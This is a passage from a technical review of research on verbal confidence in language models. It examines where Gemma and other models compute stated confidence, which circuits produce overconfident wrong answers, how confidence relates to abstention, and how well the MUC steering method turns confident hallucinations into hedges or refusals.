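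The instruction to solve the problem could still change how the model represents its confidence, because the model may start preparing a solution while it reads the prompt. But the two prompts also end differently. The confidence prompt ends with "Confidence:", where the next token should be the rating. The joint prompt ends with a template for the final answer, so its last token may reflect a different stage of the task. A fairer comparison would keep the ending the same and vary only whether the model has to solve the problem. Moving the rating after the solution would directly test the effect of written reasoning.

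The reversal might also come from something other than confidence or accuracy, such as problem length. Suppose longer problems have lower accuracy but get higher ratings under the joint prompt. In a space with separate axes for accuracy, confidence and length, the accuracy difference might be (1, 0, −2) and the confidence difference (0, 1, 2). Their cosine is −0.8, even though the accuracy and confidence axes are at right angles. Length would then be distorting the model's ratings, which is a real fault, but the model would not be representing confidence as the opposite of accuracy.

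### Does changing one change the other?

Correlations and angles can't show whether expressed and internal uncertainty are causally independent. Researchers have to change each one and measure the effect on the other, since the influence might run only from internal uncertainty to the wording.

The removal test deletes directions from the data given to a probe, not from the model while it runs, so it is not such an intervention. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) shows why this difference matters. Deleting three directions from a model's activations on medical questions cut a classifier's accuracy from 51.4 to 25.8 percent, but steering the model along the same directions produced no reliable change in its behaviour. Even the drop in accuracy disappeared when the researchers tested the directions on data they had not used to find them.

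Cosine similarity between steering vectors is also a poor guide to what steering will do. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), vectors from different settings had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 in Qwen3.5 9B, but steering with them didn't change the model's behaviour. In another model, a vector from one dataset also worked on a second dataset, even though the vectors from the two datasets were not aligned.

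Miao and Ungar's main steering experiments can't test independence either. They changed the stated confidence under the confidence prompt, where the model gives no answer, and measured accuracy in a separate run without steering, so accuracy could not have changed whether or not the two are related. They also steered stated confidence under the joint prompt, and report that the more they changed it, the more accuracy fell. This is evidence against independence, but they give no figures and no comparison with random vectors, so the steering may just have disrupted the model.

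The evidence on hedged wording is mostly examples. In the Manhattan example, moderate steering along the VUF changed the wording but not the answer. This doesn't show whether the model's internal uncertainty changed, because semantic entropy can't be computed from a single answer.

A direct test would sample ten answers at each steering strength and measure their entropy. It would have to exclude refusals, because if three of ten matching answers became refusals, the entropy would rise from 0 to 0.61 even if the other seven still agreed. The reverse test would raise the semantic entropy, which could be done through the neurons that Han and colleagues found to affect it, and count the hedges. If the answers became more varied but no more hedged, the model's wording would not be responding to its uncertainty.

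## What a stated confidence score reads out

Suppose a model answers a question with "Bournemouth" and, when asked how sure it is, replies "70 percent". The model may have computed this number when asked for it, or retrieved an assessment it had stored earlier. The number may come from the token probabilities for "Bournemouth" or from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. It may estimate the chance that the answer is correct, or it may reflect how likely the model is to stand by the answer. In the latter case, a model that stands by its confident hallucinations would also give them high scores.

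Neuroscientists have a similar debate about people and animals. In first-order accounts, confidence comes from the same signal that produced the choice, while in second-order accounts a partly separate process evaluates the choice afterwards. Only a second-order system can detect its own error right after making it, because the signal that produced an answer always favours that answer. Most of the evidence on language models comes from a group at Google DeepMind that mainly studied the company's own Gemma models.

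### Where the signal first appears

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, produces the rating. They showed the model a trivia question and the answer it gave earlier, followed by a line break. They then told it to choose one of ten classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended the prompt with "Confidence:". The next token begins the rating.

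The line break comes before the request for a rating, and later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the activation at the line break can't reflect the request. If changing that activation changes the rating, the model must have stored something relevant before processing the request.

The researchers changed the activations in four ways, each time at one token and one layer. For steering, they made a vector by subtracting the mean activation for 25 answers rated "No chance" from the mean for 25 rated "Almost certain". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector doesn't reflect the difference between right and wrong answers. None of the answers in the dataset contained hedges, so it doesn't reflect hedged wording either.

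For patching, they replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages. This hid the answer from the model, and its ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored one original activation and measured how much of the confidence came back. For mean ablation, they replaced one activation with an average over high- and low-confidence questions. For swapping, they copied an activation from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, or the reverse. Since any foreign activation may disturb the model, they compared the effect with that of swaps between questions with similar ratings.

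| Intervention | At the line break after the answer | At the final colon | At the token after the line break (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest at layers 21–25 | Strongest at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Patching | 24% of confidence restored at layer 25 | Almost all restored, after layer 30 | None restored |
| Mean ablation | Partial disruption, peaking at layer 25 | Partial disruption, after layer 30 | No effect |
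| Swapping | Rating moves towards the donor's, most at layer 26 | The same, at later layers | No effect |

The strong effects at the final colon are unsurprising, because the model converts the vector there directly into the rating. The effects at the line break, which peak several layers earlier, are more informative. The swaps show that the line break holds information about confidence specifically, because the rating moved towards the donor's even though the question and answer stayed the same.

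Kumaran and colleagues traced the signal between tokens by blocking attention between chosen positions. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10 percent of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking attention from the colon to the line break also had no effect, but the instructions contain more than a hundred tokens, any of which could relay the signal. With a much shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking attention from the colon to the line break changed about 21 percent of ratings, with the largest effect at layers 30–36. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer changed about 20 percent, at layers 22–28. The signal therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

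Stored confidence is probably not the only route. With the long prompt, blocking all later tokens from reading the answer changed 70 percent of ratings, and blocking all of them except the line break changed 40 percent. Some of the missing information may normally reach the rating through the instruction tokens, which come after the request begins. Kumaran and colleagues therefore call stored confidence the dominant route.

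The experiments also used answers that the model had written earlier and then read in a new prompt. Kumaran and colleagues argue that reading an answer produces the same activation as writing it, but this is true only if the preceding text is identical. In their experiment the text differed, because the prompt that first produced the answers began with instructions about confidence. The results show that the model assesses a finished answer before anyone asks it to, but they are weaker evidence that it does so while writing an answer in ordinary conversation.

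The main results held with numerical ratings, on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, patching and swapping at the line break still worked, but ablating the line break had no effect. Information about confidence was spread through the model's written reasoning, so it could probably reach the final colon from there.

### Beyond token probabilities

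The probabilities of an answer's tokens explain little of the variance in stated confidence, which suggests that stated confidence does more than repeat them. Kumaran and colleagues summarised the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens by their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and by the values for the first and last tokens. Together these six measures explained 10 percent of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the layer 40 activations at the line break explained a further 38 percent. In another analysis in the paper, a probe with a different penalty on large weights explained about 75 percent in total, so 38 percent probably understates how much information about stated confidence the activations contain.

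Despite the extra information, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the average token log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the extra variance as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But some of the 5,376 entries in this model's activations may record other things that influence ratings, such as how familiar the topic is, and the regression can't separate these from an evaluation of the answer.

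It is also unclear how much of the evaluation happens after the answer. In the trivia experiments, steering, patching and ablation at the last token before the answer had no effect on the rating, and a probe there explained only about 20 percent of its variance. On multiple-choice questions, however, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that activations at the same point explained 39 percent. Most of this came from information that was not in the calibrated log-probability. Multiple-choice prompts list the options, so the model can start to assess them before it chooses one.

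### The components that write a high score

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce high confidence scores for wrong answers. They studied Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the researchers replaced it with the correct one, left the rest of the text unchanged, and ran the rating step again.

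A rating can be any of a hundred numbers, so they measured how strongly the model leaned towards high ones. Their measure uses logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities:

logit difference = mean logit of 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99 − mean logit of 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30.

When a model splits a number into several tokens, the researchers used the first token. When they replaced the wrong answer with the true one, the change in this difference correlated with the change in the stated number at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama.

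One might expect the true answer to raise the score, but in many cases it lowered it sharply. Zhao and colleagues kept these cases, in which the model had been confident in its own wrong answer and was much less confident in the right one. They then gave every connection between two components a score, which multiplies two quantities:

- how much the first component's output differs between the two versions of the prompt
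- how sensitive the logit difference is to the second component's input, averaged over five points between the two versions

If the output differs by 2 units and each unit raises the logit difference by 0.5, the connection scores 1.

Qwen has 527,743 such connections. Removing the 3,000 with the highest scores, less than 0.6 percent of the total, reduced the logit difference on PopQA from 10.05 to 2.13, a drop of 79 percent. Across both models on PopQA and NQ-Open, the drop was 74 to 79 percent. The paper gives no figure for removing 3,000 random connections, so general damage to the model may account for part of this. But such damage can't explain why keeping only the top-scoring connections preserved most of the effect.

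The researchers ranked the components' importance by adding up the scores of each one's connections. In Qwen, the top components were mainly MLPs in layers 24 to 35, near the end of the network. In Llama, several early MLPs ranked highly, but disabling them one at a time had no effect. Two attention heads in layers 13 and 14 and some later MLPs had a larger effect. Eight of Qwen's top ten components on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other datasets. Steering the top ten brought stated confidence closer to accuracy.

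These components do not seem to respond to whether an answer is true. Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's wrong answers on PopQA with four kinds of alternatives. In one case, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation.

| Replacement for the model's answer | Example | Mean change in logit difference | Top ten components shared with the first search |
|---|---|---|---|
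| True answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| True answer, worded differently | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

All four lowered the logit difference by about the same amount because each removed the model's own answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components write a score for the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

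### Can an evaluation ignore correctness?

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the idea that stated confidence evaluates how well an answer fits the question, but a model can only compare an answer with what it has learned. If it has learned to associate Feilden with architecture, "politician" and "priest" both fit badly, and a working evaluation would give both low scores. Such an evaluation would look insensitive to correctness on questions where the model has learned something false.

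The components found also depend on the cases searched. Zhao and colleagues first used only wrong answers whose high confidence scores fell when the true answer replaced them. They repeated the search on cases where the true answer raised the score, and none of the new top ten components matched the old ones. The model may therefore have other components that favour right answers. "Insensitive to correctness" describes the components behind confident errors, not everything that affects the score.

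The two studies also looked at different stages. Zhao and colleagues intervened at the last token before the rating, where a component may just pass on an assessment the model made earlier. Their models were also much smaller than Gemma 3 27B.

When Zhao and colleagues searched for the components that produce the answer, only three of the top ten were also in the top ten for confidence. This fits the DeepMind finding that stated confidence depends on more than the signal that selected the answer.

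### Correctness or commitment?

Kumaran tested what stated confidence predicts. A model answers a question and rates its confidence. In a separate prompt, it sees its answer again and decides whether to show it to a user or to abstain and say "I don't know". The measure of interest is

gap = AUROC for predicting abstention − AUROC for predicting correctness.

The tests covered eight models, four of them reasoning models, and four datasets. Over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the average gap was 0.16 for stated confidence and close to zero for the calibrated log-probability. In the four models without reasoning, the log-probability also predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings in words. The gap remained when the abstention prompt no longer advised that it is "better to be safe than sorry", although removing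 this advice reduced GPT-4o's abstention rate on one set of questions from 72 to 35 percent.

If stated confidence predicts abstention better than it predicts correctness, that gap alone does not show that it measures something other than correctness. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with confidence 0.9, nine of them right, and ten with confidence 0.6, six of them right. It abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.8. Its confidence then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.70, a gap of 0.30.

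Kumaran therefore fitted a straight line predicting stated confidence from the calibrated log-probability and kept the remainder, which is the part the line could not account for. If stated confidence were only a noisier reading of the same evidence, this remainder would be noise and would predict nothing. The table gives medians over the eight combinations of model and dataset without reasoning, using ratings in words.

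| Remainder | AUROC for abstention | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part shared with log-probability | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Log-probability, without the part shared with stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

After removing the part of stated confidence explained by final-answer probabilities, the rest still predicted abstention but predicted correctness no better than chance. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. The result is less clear for reasoning models, because their final-answer probabilities are often close to 1 and so are a poor measure of the evidence for an answer. In four of the seven combinations where both measures were available, stated confidence predicted correctness better than final-answer probability did.

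The remainder may still be an estimate of correctness, though a poor one. The prompts for the rating and the abstention decision both show the model its finished answer, whereas the log-probability is taken when the model chooses that answer. The model may therefore compute a second estimate of whether the finished answer is correct and use it for both tasks. This second estimate would predict abstention even if it were often wrong. Kumaran accepts that an estimate of correctness need not be accurate to count as confidence.

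A related experiment in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) supports this possibility. Gemma 3 27B was shown its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. Log-probability predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.83. Among wrong answers alone, log-probability predicted the verdicts no better than chance (0.48), while stated confidence reached 0.74. So the information that stated confidence adds to log-probability also helps predict whether the model will judge its answer correct.

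One way to distinguish the two accounts would be to tell the model, before it gives its rating, that errors have very serious consequences. This should make it less ready to commit to an answer without changing its estimate of whether the answer is right. If its stated confidence fell, that would be evidence that the score reflects readiness to commit.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B, using the activation just after the answer and before any mention of abstaining. A probe for the later decision to abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one for correctness reached 0.66. Stated confidence and log-probability together predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations contain information about it that is missing from both scores. Abstention is easier to predict from activations than correctness is, because it depends on the model's own computation, whereas correctness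 also depends on facts the model may never have learned.

### Acting on confidence

If models use their confidence, changing it should change what they do. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues gave models four-option factual questions, then repeated them with abstaining as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 57 percent of the questions, but its accuracy was only slightly higher on the rest (69 percent) than on the full set (64 percent).

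In all four models tested, stated confidence and calibrated log-probability each helped predict whether the model would abstain, even when the other was already known. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence predicted correctness less well than calibrated log-probability did.

To test for causation, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The model abstained on 66.5 percent of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence, 28.2 percent without steering, and 7.0 percent with the strongest push towards high confidence. Between the two extremes, accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2 to 53.7 percent.

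The size of this effect partly follows from how the steering vector was built. Questions were ranked by the probability of the best answer minus that of the abstain option, and the vector is the mean activation on high-ranked questions minus the mean on low-ranked ones. It therefore points partly towards abstaining less, whatever the model's confidence. A vector built from prompts without an abstain option would be a better test of whether confidence drives the decision to abstain.

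The same study told models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. Abstention rose with the threshold, but GPT-4o was far more cautious than instructed. According to a statistical model fitted to its choices, when its confidence calibrated from log-probabilities was 80 percent, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46 percent.

Low confidence alone isn't enough to correct an error, because the model must also produce a better answer. In the error-correction study, Kumaran and colleagues let Gemma 3 27B answer again after it had judged its first answer, which raised accuracy from 75.5 to 79.2 percent. The model judged 98 percent of its right answers to be correct, but also 68 percent of its wrong ones.

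When the model changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right about a third of the time. Stated confidence, log-probability and the strength of the verdict together could not predict which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.475). A probe on the activations at the line break after the first answer did a little better than guessing (0.614), and the corresponding probe in Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.774. Activations after the answer may therefore contain some information about whether the model can find a better one.

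Patching pointed to a stored signal, as in the confidence experiments. When the answer's tokens were blanked out, Gemma could no longer tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the activation at the line break brought back about 74 percent of this ability. Ablating the line break alone had no effect on error detection, because the answer's last token carried much the same signal. Around layer 27, ablating both did more damage than ablating the answer's last token alone. The line break is therefore one of the places where the model stores its assessment.

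### Why some directions overlap and others do not

These studies give mixed evidence on whether stated confidence has its own direction. In the June study, Kumaran computed one direction for stated confidence and one for calibrated log-probability. The cosine between them was 0.35 to 0.48 in layers 31 to 40 of Gemma 4 31B and about 0.80 at layer 32 of Gemma 3 27B, both far above chance. But the probes for abstention and correctness in Gemma 4 had a cosine of −0.01, and Miao and Ungar's probes for stated confidence and accuracy were also nearly perpendicular.

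Log-probability is a property of the model's output, while correctness also depends on the world, so log-probability can be a poor predictor of correctness. On the multiple-choice questions in the abstention study, calibrated log-probability predicted Gemma 3's correctness with an AUROC of 0.62. A direction for stated confidence can therefore be close to a direction for log-probability and still be almost perpendicular to one for correctness.

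The researchers also built the directions differently. The high cosines are between differences in means, and the low ones are between probe weights. This choice of method can change the cosine even when the activations are the same. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances of 4 and 1. Questions with high and low stated confidence differ by (4, 1) on average, and questions with high and low log-probability differ by (4, −1). These differences have a cosine of 15/17, or 0.88. A simple linear probe divides each entry of a difference by that entry's variance, which gives weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is zero.

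The choice of questions may add to the overlap. For Gemma 4, Kumaran took the 100 correct answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest, then did the same for log-probability. The two scores are correlated, so some questions probably appeared in both sets. The overlap between the same two quantities also varied by model, and was about twice as large in Gemma 3 as in Gemma 4.

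To test whether stated confidence has an effect of its own, Kumaran took the stated-confidence direction, removed the part that lay along the log-probability direction, and steered Gemma 4 with the rest. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already abstained on only about 15 percent of questions. The part of the log-probability direction that did not lie along the stated-confidence direction also changed how often the model abstained, so each direction has a separate effect on Gemma 4's behaviour.

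Kumaran did not repeat this test in Gemma 3 because the two directions were too close together. Steering meant to change only the confidence score that Gemma 3 reports could also change how it chooses its answers.

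## Steering hedged wording to match semantic uncertainty

Ji and colleagues used the verbal uncertainty feature (VUF) to build Mechanistic Uncertainty Calibration (MUC), a correction for false answers stated without hedging. A detector first flags answers that are likely to be false. The model then answers again while MUC steers it along the VUF. The steering is stronger when the model's sampled answers differ in meaning but its wording expresses little doubt.

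### Detecting false answers with two scores

The detector is a logistic regression with two inputs for each question, the semantic entropy of the sampled answers and their verbal uncertainty (VU). It converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The table shows the AUROC for detecting false answers with each input alone and with both.

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Verbal uncertainty | Both |
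|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.721 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NQ-Open | 0.653 | 0.540 | 0.660 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 0.712 | 0.623 | 0.757 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.730 |
| Mistral 7B, NQ-Open | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.690 |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 0.660 | 0.711 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.722 | 0.728 | 0.747 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NQ-Open | 0.567 | 0.619 | 0.624 |
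| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.754 |

Adding verbal uncertainty to semantic entropy raised the AUROC by 0.055 on average, with gains ranging from 0.005 for Llama on TriviaQA to 0.220 for Qwen on PopQA. For Qwen on PopQA, verbal uncertainty alone did slightly better than the two together. Compared with the better single score for each model and dataset, the combination gained only 0.018 on average.

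Refusals probably account for much of the gain on PopQA. Without steering, Qwen refused 37.1 percent of the questions, answered 18.1 percent correctly and answered 44.8 percent falsely, so refusals make up 67 percent of the responses that aren't false. If a detector gave all refusals one score and all answers another, it could correctly rank 67 percent of the pairs of a false answer and a response that isn't false, and it would tie on the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.84, compared with 0.754 for the real detector. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.82, compared with 0.757. Readers can already tell an answer from a refusal, so a more useful test would leave refusals out.

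Ji and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence that false answers come from a mismatch between high semantic entropy and low verbal uncertainty. If so, the regression should give verbal uncertainty a negative weight, but they don't report the weights. A related test suggests that the sign varies between datasets. A probe for verbal uncertainty detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.68 on TriviaQA but 0.36 on PopQA, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because doubtful wording tends to accompany wrong answers on TriviaQA but usually means a refusal on PopQA. Verbal uncertainty may therefore help on TriviaQA simply as another sign of doubt.

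A broader comparison also found that verbal signals are better at finding doubt than at finding confident errors. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested 14 published methods, including the VUF, on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They reworded each question in up to 30 ways and varied the instructions and sampling settings. They then sorted the questions that the model had originally answered wrongly into three groups:

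- **Recoverable errors.** At least one version of the question gets the right answer.
- **Persistent errors.** Every version gets a wrong answer with no expression of doubt.
- **Expressed uncertainty.** No version gets the right answer, and at least one gets a hedge or a refusal.

Methods that use verbal uncertainty were best at detecting questions where the model expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting persistent errors. This result combines the VUF with one other method, so it doesn't show how the VUF performed alone. It also follows partly from the definitions, since an error counts as persistent only if the model doesn't hedge.

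Kim and colleagues treat it as a failure when a method flags a question with expressed uncertainty, because they don't count expressed doubt as hallucination. But a question goes in that group if the model says "I don't know" to any version of it, even if the model answered the original wrongly and without hedging. A reader who saw that answer would still want a warning. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", the share of persistent errors fell from 36 to 4 percent, and most of those questions moved to the expressed-uncertainty group.

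### How MUC sets the strength

For each flagged answer, MUC steers along the VUF with a strength that depends on the question:

α = clip(*s* − *v*, 0, *c*).

Here *s* is the semantic entropy divided by its maximum (ln 10 for ten samples), *v* is the verbal uncertainty and *c* is a cap chosen for each model. The clip function sets negative gaps to 0 and gaps above *c* to *c*.

Suppose a model's answers to a question have a normalised entropy of 0.62 and a verbal uncertainty of 0.10, a gap of 0.52. MUC caps the steering strength at 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, so it would steer that model with a strength of 0.52. The cap for Mistral is 0.4, so Mistral would be steered with a strength of 0.4.

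Because the lower limit is zero, MUC can make a model's wording more uncertain but never less. If a model refuses a question ten times out of ten, its entropy is 0 and its verbal uncertainty is 1. The gap is −1, so MUC leaves the refusal unchanged. It would also keep a needless "I think" before an answer that the model gives every time.

The formula also sets the steering strength to zero for any false answer that the model repeats in every sample. For example, Llama's answer that a third divided by a half is 6 has an entropy of 0, so MUC would not change it even if the detector flagged it.

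The printed formula doesn't match the results. Both *s* and *v* lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1, and a cap above 1 should have no effect. Yet Ji and colleagues set the cap to 3.0 for Qwen and 4.0 for the larger Llama model, and Qwen's results change when the cap rises from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 5. Their code may multiply the gap by the cap instead of limiting the gap to the cap. In that case, the strength for Mistral in the example would be 0.52 × 0.4, or about 0.21.

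The steering strength α is only loosely connected to the amount of doubt it produces. A gap of 0.52 is a difference between two scores, while α is a distance in the model's activation space. The formula doesn't ensure that setting α to 0.52 raises verbal uncertainty by 0.52, and the different caps on α suggest that the same value has very different effects in different models.

### What happens to the false answers

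MUC reduced confident false answers in all four models. The table gives averages over TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA, as percentages of all questions.

| | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident false answers, before | 32.4 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 29.7 |
| Confident false answers, after | 22.3 | 29.1 | 34.6 | 23.5 |
| Part of the fall from false answers now hedged | 3.4 | 6.3 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
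| Part of the fall from false answers no longer given | 6.7 | 11.5 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Refusals, before and after | 19.1, 27.9 | 7.8, 21.2 | 16.2, 22.1 | 6.1, 10.1 |
| Right answers, before and after | 48.5, 46.4 | 45.3, 43.4 | 35.7, 34.9 | 64.1, 62.9 |

The relative reductions are 31, 38, 28 and 21 percent, which Ji and colleagues summarise as about 30 percent. They present MUC as an alternative to abstention that expresses nuanced doubt in the answer itself. But in Llama 8B, only about a third of the reduction came from hedging, and the rest came from refusals. Every response counts as right, false or a refusal, so the 8.8-point rise in refusals matches a 6.7-point fall in false answers plus a 2.1-point fall in right ones. Refusals also accounted for about two thirds of the reduction in Mistral. Hedging accounted for more than half only in Qwen and the larger Llama model.

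The averages combine very different results across datasets. On PopQA, Mistral's confident false answers fell from 58.2 to 26.7 percent, the largest drop in the study. Of those 31.5 points, 25.7 came from false answers that the model no longer gave, and its refusal rate rose from 15.4 to 43.6 percent. Qwen's result on TriviaQA was much closer to what the method is meant to do, since hedging accounted for 11.0 points of its 14.5-point drop.

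The refusals are at least selective. Llama 8B refused an extra 8.8 percent of questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell by 2.1 points. The same number of random refusals among the questions it had answered would have lowered that share by about 5.3 points, because 60 percent of its answers were right. The accuracy of the answers it still gave rose from 60 to 64 percent, and Mistral's rose from 49 to 55 percent. Whether this is worth the lost answers depends on the use. A false answer about a drug dose could do much more harm than a refusal, while someone playing a trivia game might prefer a guess.

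The figures for hedging are less certain because they depend on the threshold for counting an answer as hedged. Ji and colleagues calculate this threshold from the verbal uncertainty scores and count a false answer as confident if it scores below it. For the results before steering, however, they count every false answer as confident because, according to the preprint, hedged answers other than refusals were rare. If a few false answers were already above the threshold, they would count as newly hedged even if steering had no effect on them.

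The correlation between verbal uncertainty and semantic entropy also rose, from 0.34 to 0.55 in Llama 8B and from 0.28 to 0.60 in Mistral. Because MUC uses the entropy to calculate how strongly to steer, this mainly confirms that the steering works as designed. It doesn't show that the wording became a better indicator of whether an answer is correct.

The verbal uncertainty of correct and incorrect responses is more relevant. In Llama 8B, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.61 for incorrect responses and from 0.17 to 0.20 for correct ones. However, 0.49 is too high for a set of false answers stated without hedging, so the incorrect responses probably include refusals. If so, additional refusals would raise the average even if no answer became more hedged.

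Ji and colleagues count it as an advantage that MUC needs no special prompt, but they don't report what happens when the model is simply told to hedge if it is unsure, even though they already use such a prompt to measure verbal uncertainty. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that an instruction alone can produce many admissions of ignorance, although they counted a question if any one of many attempts produced an admission. MUC would have to work better than that instruction to justify the extra work of sampling ten answers, grouping them, scoring their wording and generating a new answer.

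### Hedging an answer does not correct it

MUC isn't designed to correct false answers, so 30 percent fewer confident hallucinations doesn't mean 30 percent more right answers. In fact, the share of right answers fell slightly in every model. Kim and colleagues count an error as mitigated only if the answer becomes right, so by their standard MUC has no benefit. That standard seems too strict, because when the model is guessing, "maybe Bournemouth" is a better response for a reader than "Bournemouth".

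Other methods try to change the answer itself. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) presents USteer, which calculates how small changes to the activations would affect a confidence score. While the model writes, USteer moves the activations at intermediate layers in the direction that raises the score. This is meant to improve the answer by reducing the model's internal uncertainty, whereas MUC makes the wording more doubtful to reflect that uncertainty.

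MUC can make a right answer sound doubtful or turn it into a refusal. Steering towards confidence could instead make a model give the same false answer in every sample when its answers would otherwise have varied, which would remove the variation that MUC relies on. Neither approach has an obvious way to deal with a false answer that the model is already sure of.

### From hedge to refusal

In the Manhattan example, a stronger push turned Llama's hedged answer into a refusal. Ji and colleagues give its answers at three strengths, which show how abrupt the change was:

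| Strength α | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | Says it is uncertain, names the Harlem, and adds that it is sometimes considered a strait |
| 0.70 | Says it is not certain, and names the Harlem |
| 1.4 | Says it is unable to verify the name |

Increasing the strength fivefold, from 0.14 to 0.70, barely changed how doubtful the answer sounded. Doubling it to 1.4 removed the answer. If other questions behave the same way, small differences in strength won't produce matching differences in doubt, and a larger gap will mainly make a refusal more likely. A strength of 1.4 is above Llama's cap, but the rise in Llama's refusals shows that many answers turn into refusals even within the cap.

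The results are more favourable in a test on a whole dataset, TriviaQA, in which Ji and colleagues varied Qwen's cap. The table's figures for hedged answers and refusals are derived from the rates they report.

| Cap | Confident false answers | Hedged false answers | Refusals | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 37.9% | 0% | 3.5% | 58.6% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 8.1% | 6.3% | 58.3% |
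| 3 | 23.4% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 18.6% | 14.3% | 9.2% | 57.9% |

With the highest cap, Qwen gave about half as many confident false answers and lost only 0.7 points of correct ones. Hedged answers and refusals both increased with strength, and most of the improvement still came from hedging. This is the best trade-off in the paper, but it comes from one model on the dataset where MUC produced the most hedging. Results on PopQA, where refusals dominate, might be very different.

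The right answers that Qwen lost had an average semantic entropy of 1.98 (0.86 on the scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.43 (0.19) for those it kept. Some of the lost answers may have been lucky guesses, in which case doubt was appropriate. Others may resemble the Grand National answer, where the samples agreed on the horse and differed only in the details. Measuring entropy by comparing only the part of each sample that answers the question would reduce these losses without weakening the steering.

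### How much of the effect comes from the direction

To test whether the VUF itself matters, Ji and colleagues steered the same flagged answers in Llama 8B with random vectors instead, at the same strengths. The table shows the rate of confident false answers.

| Dataset | No steering | Random vector | VUF | Share of the fall due to the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3% | 20.1% | 19.0% | 26% |
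| NQ-Open | 40.2% | 35.2% | 26.2% | 64% |
| PopQA | 33.7% | 28.8% | 21.6% | 60% |

The last column shows the extra fall from using the VUF as a share of the total fall. On PopQA, for example, it is 7.2 out of 12.1 points. This calculation assumes that any push of a given strength causes about the same general disturbance, and that the VUF's own effect adds to it. Across the three datasets, the VUF accounts for 57 percent of the fall, or about 5.8 points out of an average of 10.1.

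On TriviaQA, almost three quarters of the improvement appeared without the VUF. The remaining difference of 1.1 points is 11 questions out of 1,000 and may be due to chance. So for Llama on TriviaQA, there is little evidence from the study that steering along the VUF is better than disturbing the model at random. On the other two datasets, the difference is much too large to be due to chance. Ji and colleagues ran this control only on Llama 8B, so we don't know how much of the larger reduction in Mistral came from the VUF.

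It is unclear why random vectors work. A random vector in Llama's 4,096 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the VUF, so it can't produce much doubt through that direction. On TriviaQA, the average verbal uncertainty of incorrect answers stayed at 0.50 with random vectors, and that of correct answers rose only from 0.16 to 0.17. The random vectors may have turned some incorrect answers into refusals or different answers. Some incorrect answers may also have been above the hedging threshold before steering. The rates of refusals and correct answers under random steering would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

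The random vectors may also have been longer than the VUF. Ji and colleagues matched their "value range" to the VUF's, which doesn't guarantee equal length. The VUF has a length of one. If its entries ranged from −0.1 to 0.1, a random vector with entries spread evenly over that range would have a length of about 3.7. It would disturb the model more than the VUF does, so the control would understate how much of the effect comes from the VUF's direction.

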